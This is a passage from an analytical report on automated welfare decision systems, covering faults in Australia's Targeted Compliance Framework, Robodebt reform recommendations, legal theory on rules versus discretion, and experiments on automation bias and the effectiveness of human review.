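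But the system had already imposed the first penalty, a payment suspension, before the conversation, so the person had to explain themselves while without income. Job seekers outside the Penalty Zone had five business days to give a reason before a suspension took effect. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia review the automatic suspensions and ideally give everyone the same five days.

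Officials also often disagreed with providers earlier in the process. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who had enough demerits to face the Penalty Zone. It found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their job plan, so many had been collecting demerits under a plan they could not have followed. In about 60% of those cases, the finding was based on information the person had only just disclosed.

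This success rate depended on people being willing to tell a stranger about an illness or a violent partner. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of interviews and found the providers' notes thin and generic. In the examples they reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well the person could speak up for themselves. An official who knows only what a frightened or inarticulate person manages to say over the phone is a much weaker safeguard than one would expect from the 51% figure.

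Review offered limited help. People could not appeal against the five demerits or the capability assessment that put them in the Penalty Zone. They could challenge a cancellation, but the template letter's only explanation was that they had lacked a reasonable excuse, and it mentioned the right of review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded interviews, the official imposing the penalty did not mention that right.

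Facts about individual cases therefore came largely from contractors, whom DEWR supervised loosely. In desk reviews of provider reports, DEWR removed 17% to 19% of the recorded failures that were moving people towards a penalty. The Ombudsman could not establish what DEWR did with this information. Over two years, DEWR issued 11 warning notices and put one provider on a performance improvement plan, although it also recovered $7.07 million from providers.

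### Faults in the software itself

The framework's software followed fixed rules about demerits, deadlines and zones rather than learning from data, but it was still unreliable. In April 2020, DEWR's technical staff noticed that the system was keeping people in the Penalty Zone for too long. They found a second fault with the same effect in 2021, after a policy change. The department did not fix the two faults until August and September 2023, by which time they had affected 1,165 people.

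Those repairs created a third error. The system failed to release some people from the Penalty Zone after staff removed a demerit, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A fourth error, present since 2018, moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing them.

Deloitte, which DEWR had engaged to review the system, reported in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions and found that its logic matched neither the policy nor the intention of the legislation. Staff who talked to job seekers could correct a provider's mistake, but they were unlikely to notice when the computer had put someone in the wrong zone, because they relied on it for that information.

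### The return of automatic cancellations

Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that DEWR was taking the software out of service for several months for a major upgrade. The department planned to restore the penalties in stages. In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), its secretary promised to resume each penalty only when satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law.

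According to DEWR, two powers came back on 26 October 2026. One is to cancel payments for people who do not "reconnect" within four weeks of a missed obligation, usually by contacting their provider or completing the task. The other is to suspend payments for people who refuse work. People Matters (2026) reported that the provisions on persistent failures, which include the cancellations that the Ombudsman had found unlawful, should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

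The reconnection power affects far more people than the power the Ombudsman investigated. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, said that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in the year before the pause. The statement, joined by four other organisations, also quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally.

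That estimate is more than 300 times the Ombudsman's figure of 964, but the two count different decisions. The Ombudsman counted cancellations for persistent failures and separately noted concerns about the reconnection power. In one known fault, the software counted the four weeks from the notice of the failure instead of the notice of the reconnection requirement, which gave people two fewer days. The 310,000 figure remains an advocacy group's estimate, but an error in a widely applied deadline could plausibly affect that many people, unlike a rule that an official applies 36 times a month.

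DEWR and the advocates on its own reference group disagree about whether it has corrected the problem. DEWR maintains that a provision returns only once it is lawful. The advocates replied that it had not shown this and had left their questions largely unanswered. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre objected that the restored rules allow complete cancellation without human oversight. If so, the reconnection power involves less of a human step than the cancellations for persistent failures did when the Ombudsman condemned them. It may still be lawful, because a fixed deadline can leave officials nothing to weigh. The argument would then be about whether parliament should have written such a rule.

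### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into Robodebt made two recommendations on automation in July 2023. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (Recommendation 17.1). It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, that departments should explain on their websites in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness, bias and ease of use (Recommendation 17.2).

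The government accepted both recommendations that November, but each asked it only to "consider" a reform, so it committed to little. Neither recommendation would require a person to examine a case before a decision takes effect.

Published business rules would have helped expose the unlawful cancellations, because any welfare lawyer could have compared a rule that cancelled payments automatically with a section containing the word "may". An audit body would have helped only if it checked the software against the Act. If it had checked the software against the department's own instructions, as DEWR's testers did, it would have found nothing wrong.

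The 2022 amendment required DEWR's secretary to issue a digital protections framework, a binding instrument covering fairness, transparency, privacy and freedom from bias in employment services. The department drafted the framework but postponed it after the Royal Commission reported, so that it would fit the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that the secretary could have issued it and revised it later. In October 2026, a week before the cancellations resumed, the Australian Council of Social Service was still objecting that the framework was not in place.

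### Carney's test of the reforms

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the former tribunal member Terry Carney (2026) asks how the reformed system would handle another Robodebt. He cites the government's March 2026 implementation update for the view that the Royal Commission's recommended reforms to accountability bodies are largely complete. He then tests the reformed system against two hypothetical schemes. One has all the features of Robodebt except its illegality. The other uses machine learning or a large language model and promises results that appeal to politicians.

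The first scheme matters because only the courts brought Robodebt down, and they did so on a point of law. If a future scheme contained a gross factual or mathematical error but broke no statute, judges would have much weaker grounds for stopping it. Carney doubts that either scheme would have ended under the old arrangements without a change of government.

Carney tests the new arrangements by following a grievance through them. People must first discover that a machine was involved, then have a way to get their own case reviewed. A successful review must lead the agency to correct the cases of everyone else affected, and ministers and officials must give up the savings that motivated the scheme. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate routes for individual complaints and offer some promising but untested ways of dealing with systemic harm, but do little about the pressures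 inside government that produce such schemes. He also finds the transparency guarantees still inadequate, so a new scheme's workings could stay secret as Robodebt's did.

His second imaginary scheme would make errors even harder to discover. Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework both used fixed rules, and the fault Michigan found most often was one of simple arithmetic. Once outsiders knew the method, they could explain in a sentence why it was wrong. Among the systems discussed so far, only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and it was used to select people for checks. A learned model that calculated entitlements might make errors with no single false step for a lawyer to identify.

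Carney distinguishes three kinds of accountability: preventive protections before launch, such as the open hearings that American agencies hold on new rules; tribunals that can remake a decision; and the courts. He considers the preventive kind problematic for mass decisions in human services. Australia relies mostly on tribunals, and he argues that all three have failed against similar automated welfare schemes in different countries. Much of the burden also falls on the people affected, who must learn the rules, gather documents and bear the stress of a dispute, and those with the fewest resources are the least able to do so.

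The Targeted Compliance Framework adds a practical difficulty to Carney's case. An inspector who examined the cancellation software when it started in 2018 could have approved this step, because the Act then required what the software did. Four years later, parliament changed one word of the Act and made the step unlawful, but the code stayed the same. Somebody who understood both the new wording and the old software would have had to repeat the pre-launch check whenever parliament amended the Act. At DEWR, the people who understood the wording and the people who understood the software worked in different teams.

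## Theory and experiments on rules, discretion and human review

When officials eventually considered whether cancelling a payment had been the right response, they decided in about two-thirds of the Australian cases that it had not. This seems to be strong support for discretion, but governments also have good reasons to prefer strict rules, and legal theorists have debated the choice since long before computers made welfare decisions.

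### The case for strict rules

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even when this does not serve the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The people who set the limit know that some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 17-year-olds do not. An official who treated the limit as a rule of thumb would let a sensible 15-year-old drive, but one who treated it as a rule would refuse, because the limit is itself a reason for the decision.

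Schauer also imagines a police officer who may fine anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. She decides how fast the car was going, but not which speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to be excused. If she were told only to "ensure safe driving", she would decide all of this herself, and drivers would depend on her idea of safety.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials used their discretion at the Dutch office that once awarded student grants. Officials there knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Students in the same situation could get different amounts,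 depending on who handled the file and what that person happened to notice.

This is a serious argument against giving caseworkers more freedom, and the childcare scandal strengthens it. Some tax office staff added second nationalities to their fraud tips. If the same staff had been free to waive repayments for families they found deserving, they might well have done so more often for families with Dutch names.

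Strict rules also make decisions predictable, since people who know the rule can work out the result beforehand. Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate this advantage, and he puts more weight on how rules allocate power. The 55-mile limit lets whoever wrote it decide which speeds are acceptable. In a democracy that is usually a legislature, which voters can replace, while few people know the name of the official handling their benefit.

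In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules with those of standards, such as a duty to drive safely, which get their content only when somebody judges a case afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write, because its drafters must settle the details in advance. It costs less to apply, and people can more easily find out what it requires of them. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* in handling each case, it breaks even after *F* / *s* cases. With invented figures of €1 million for the extra drafting and €50 saved per case, it breaks even at 20,000 cases. Robodebt's planners expected 866,857 reviews, so a strict rule would be clearly cheaper on these costs alone.

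### Cases the rule was not meant for

Rule-makers write a rule before the cases arise, so it leaves out some cases that its purpose would cover and includes others that the purpose would not. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Applied literally, the sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and lets in a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can produce a bad result in circumstances its drafters did not foresee.

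The Dutch all-or-nothing rule is an example. It was meant to make parents pay part of the cost of childcare and to stop the state from paying for care that nobody had provided. A parent who had paid all but €115 met both aims but still lost the whole year's benefit.

Errors of this sort change the cost comparison. Suppose a rule is wrong in a share *e* of cases and does harm *h* each time. The net saving per case is then *s* − *e* × *h*, and if that figure is negative, a larger volume increases the loss. In the earlier example, the family faced a demand €13,230 higher than a proportional one. If we take that sum as the harm, a rule that saves €50 per case does more harm than it saves once it is wrong in about 4 cases in 1,000. The €13,230 itself moves from the family to the state, so it is not a loss to society as a whole, but the demand also harms the family, and the state later pays to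 put it right. The Dutch repair should cost about €265,000 for each recognised parent, which would cancel the €50 saving on 5,300 other cases.

Lawmakers can deal with a rule's misfires by giving officials discretion or by making the rule more detailed. Kaplow separates how detailed a law should be from whether its content is fixed before or after people act. The proportional calculation that replaced the Dutch all-or-nothing rule is still a rule, and the Netherlands could have adopted it much earlier without giving caseworkers more discretion.

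Even the better rule gets some cases wrong, such as that of the mother whose childminding agency had taken the money, so somebody needs to be able to depart from it. Schauer describes several positions between following a rule blindly and ignoring it. In one, an official looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. He thinks the legal systems we know best give their rules presumptive force, meaning that a rule decides the case unless there is a strong enough reason against it. The strict reading of article 26 was unusual by this standard, because no reason was strong enough to override the rule. A hardship clause makes the rule presumptive again, provided officials use it.

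Schauer also notes a difference between narrowing and widening a rule. A doorman who lets in the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who turns away the bear, which the sign does not mention. By analogy, an official who waives part of a harsh demand would need less justification than one who invents a new ground for a debt. Schauer warns that this depends on which mistaken use of power we consider worse. A tax official might reply that waiving a debt gives away public money without parliament's permission, and Dutch officials said roughly this when they told Weekers that the law left no other option.

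Robodebt fits the theory differently, because nobody needed to depart from the Australian benefit rule. The scheme failed to establish the facts, which even Schauer's police officer must do by finding out how fast the car was going. Average-speed cameras time a car between two points. A driver who averages 60 miles per hour must have gone at least that fast at some moment, so the average proves that the driver broke a limit of 55. Someone who averages $1,000 a fortnight must likewise have earned at least $1,000 in some fortnight, but they may have received no benefit in that fortnight, so the average does not prove an overpayment.

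### From caseworkers to system designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the classic account of frontline officials, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public make policy as well as carry it out. They cope with too many cases and too little certainty by developing routines, which "effectively become the public policies they carry out", in a passage that Bovens and Zouridis quote. Lipsky did not think that governments could remove officials' discretion completely, because no instructions can cover every case.

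Bovens and Zouridis argue that in large agencies handling routine cases, computers had nearly removed it, and that the power had moved elsewhere. The student grants office is their main example:

1. Until the mid-1960s officials decided each application personally, and their superiors signed off.
2. Computers then took over the storage of data and the printing of letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, so the officials' freedom shrank further. By the early 1980s they could in practice only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and mostly pressed a button to accept.
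3. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.
4. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data. The staff who remained mostly built and maintained the systems or answered questions.

In the last phase, which Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, the people with discretion are the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn the law into code. They decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. The student grants software applied one such interpretation, of the rules on travel expenses, to every student it concerned until the administrative court rejected it.

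Moving power from caseworkers to system designers also increases it. A designer's choice affects everyone the system assesses, and the system contains no second opinion to compare it with, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects the people on one list and a colleague may decide differently.

The table applies the idea to the two schemes. In several rows the choice ended up with managers or judges rather than programmers.

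| Choice | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | Managers, who released discrepancies in bulk | Builders of the risk model; for whole agencies, the fraud team and its managers |
| What counts as proof | Project staff, who let the tax figure stand if the recipient was silent | Caseworkers, under managers' instructions to check severely |
| Whether people get help or a second chance | Project staff, who set the deadlines and left out the telephone number | Managers, who decided in 2013 to send no reminders |
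| What a small shortfall costs | Parliament, through the benefit formula | The tax office in 2009, then the Council of State |
| Whether the person is to blame | Software, from one question about personal factors | Collection staff, partly by the size of the debt |

Australia comes closer to the pattern that Bovens and Zouridis describe. The missing telephone number also has a precedent in their article, since the Dutch agency that collected traffic fines at first left its number off the penalty notices. They were too optimistic, however, in writing that the law and its execution would in principle run completely parallel in a system-level bureaucracy because the software leaves staff no room to deviate. Robodebt's software prevented staff from deviating from its designers' instructions, but those instructions departed from the Social Security Act.

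Bovens and Zouridis also explain that software can easily apply a law that states conditions and results, but is poorly suited to a law that lists interests for an official to weigh. Both recorded failures to exercise a legal discretion in Australia involved provisions of the second type. Robodebt's 10% fee depended on whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework depended, after 2022, on whether cancelling was an appropriate response. In each case the surrounding law was mostly conditions and results, which made it easy to treat the whole process as automatable.

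The Dutch tax office fits less well, because its caseworkers kept a good deal of power. They decided whether a document was acceptable and whether a debt was due to intent or gross negligence. As Lipsky would have expected, they took shortcuts to keep the work moving, such as inferring a parent's state of mind from the size of the debt. So Dutch parents had the disadvantages of both systems, because the rule was too rigid to forgive a small error and officials could still decide on little evidence that somebody was a cheat.

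In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis proposed remedies close to those that inquiries recommended two decades later. They wanted parliament to be able to examine how an agency turns law into software, possibly helped by a special supervisor. They wanted agencies to put their decision trees online so that citizens and interest groups could check them. They also proposed hardship clauses that let people raise circumstances the system does not recognise, and said a charter could guarantee that an employee would look at an individual case on request. The last two proposals rely on people asking, and only about 0.6% of those whom the Australian agency offered a review asked for one. At that rate, even a perfect reviewer would correct at most 60 debts per 10,000 people offered a review, however many were wrong.

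### Experiments on whether reviewers correct software

An obvious answer is to have a person review every decision, but the value of that review depends on what the person does. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept what software recommends instead of looking for other information. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about school teachers using a prediction of how well each would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

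In the first experiment, 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. In it, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a machine or a person.

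The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. That may be so, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials might always have behaved differently from the public in such a test, or might have recognised what the test was about after months of news about the affair.

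The experiments found no automation bias, in that they found no difference between deference to software and deference to a human expert. Participants may still have deferred too much to both. If officials accept a wrong figure from a computer about as readily as one from a colleague, the label "computer-generated" is not the main problem, and warning staff about algorithms will do little. Australian compliance officers averaged incomes by hand in 2015, before there was any online system, because their instructions required it.

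*‘Just like I thought’* found a related pattern in an experiment where Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime is likely. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation did not increase their trust in it. The study concludes that officers can correct faulty software, but that fair software will not necessarily correct officers' biases.

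A reviewer who compares the software's answer with their own expectation will catch the errors that look odd to them. An official who knows how irregular casual work is might find an averaged income suspicious, while one who believes that many recipients hide their earnings would see the resulting debt as confirmation. Managers at the Dutch tax office assumed that 80% of the customers on a typical list were in the wrong, which is a poor starting point for a reviewer who relies on intuition.

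*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its view of AI. The paper credits training in decision-making and in AI, but the comparison alone cannot show that training made the difference, since people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways. The paper also concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion (distrust of software even when it is right) may need separate remedies, because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

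Human review can make decisions worse because of algorithm aversion. Suppose software is wrong in a share *w* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions but mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is then *w* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*) × *f*. The figures in the table are for a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 4% of the right ones.

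| Software wrong in | Errors left by the reviewer | Errors added by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | 16% | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| 5% of cases | 2% | 3.8% | 5.8% |

The same reviewer halves the errors of a bad system and slightly increases those of a good one. Debts calculated from averaged income were clearly closer to the first row. Software that applied the Dutch proportional formula to undisputed payments would fall well below the second row, and a routine check of its arithmetic would add little.

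Evidence from working agencies supports the idea that partial automation can be a poor compromise. Bovens and Zouridis report research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system, a program that encodes legal rules, fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This resembles automation bias more closely than anything in the teacher experiments does. The officials had to notice what the program left out, which is harder than weighing a prediction against contrary evidence in front of them.

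### What makes a human step effective

Reviewers need time first of all, because without it they can only approve. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on decision-support software and responsibility in organisations, cites research showing that automation bias falls when operators have less to keep in mind. A caseworker with a long queue and several screens has more to keep in mind. If an agency employed a hundred people to review cases at Robodebt's pace of 20,000 a week, each case would get about 11 minutes.

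Reviewers also need to see why the software reached its result. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring applications did not get this information. The police experiment suggests that an explanation is not enough by itself, and the Australian cases suggest that reviewers need evidence from outside the system as well. Services Australia's staff got such evidence by speaking to the people whom providers had reported, while the officer who reviewed Ms H's debt relied on the same employment dates as the software. An explanation of the calculation would have helped only if it had led the officer to doubt the dates.

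A reviewer with time and good information still needs authority to depart from the result. Dutch caseworkers believed they had none, and officials in the Targeted Compliance Framework had it in law but not in practice. A reviewer's authority therefore depends on the computer screen and the work instructions as much as on the Act. If the only options on the screen are "excuse" and "no excuse", an official who thinks cancellation would be too harsh has to record something untrue to prevent it.

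The last condition concerns what happens to reviewers after they decide. *Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information. Officials have a reason to look for errors if they must defend wrong debts to a tribunal, but a reason to stop looking if their managers count completed cases or if they must write a justification for cancelling a debt but not for confirming it. Colleen Taylor's email to the head of her department and Palmen's memo had no effect for years, and staff who learn of such cases may conclude that objecting is pointless.

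These conditions depend on each other. More time does not help an official who is not allowed to change the outcome, and an official with authority but no contact with the recipient will use it based on the same wrong data. Hardship clauses in other Dutch welfare laws give officials authority but change nothing else, which may be one reason they have stayed almost unused.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

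These experiments left out most of the pressures in the two schemes. No participant lost a bonus, a posting or a colleague's goodwill by disagreeing with the prediction. Participants in the teacher studies judged invented people once and were given the contradicting evidence, whereas a benefits official handles real files for years and someone has to get that evidence, often from a recipient who has not replied.

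To meet its savings target, the Dutch Benefits department moved staff from objections to extra checks in late 2018. An experiment on individual judgement cannot detect the effect of that decision, because it changed how many objections people read but not how each person read them. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the same distinction about armed forces. If senior commanders choose to rely on a flawed system, their decision causes the resulting accident, even if no operator showed automation bias.

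The laboratory results also cannot be converted into error rates for an agency. They show that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, but the size of the effect in a sample of Dutch citizens judging teachers is a poor guide to its size among officials judging childcare contracts. Field figures such as Michigan's come from real accusations, but nobody assigned the cases to staff or software at random.

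An agency could combine the strengths of both by sending a random sample of its own cases to reviewers with more time and information, then having a separate team recheck the results without knowing which cases had received the extra review. In 2017, Glenn suggested a simpler version to the Australian agency, which was to recalculate a sample of debts. This would have measured how often the software was wrong before the agency sent most of its letters.
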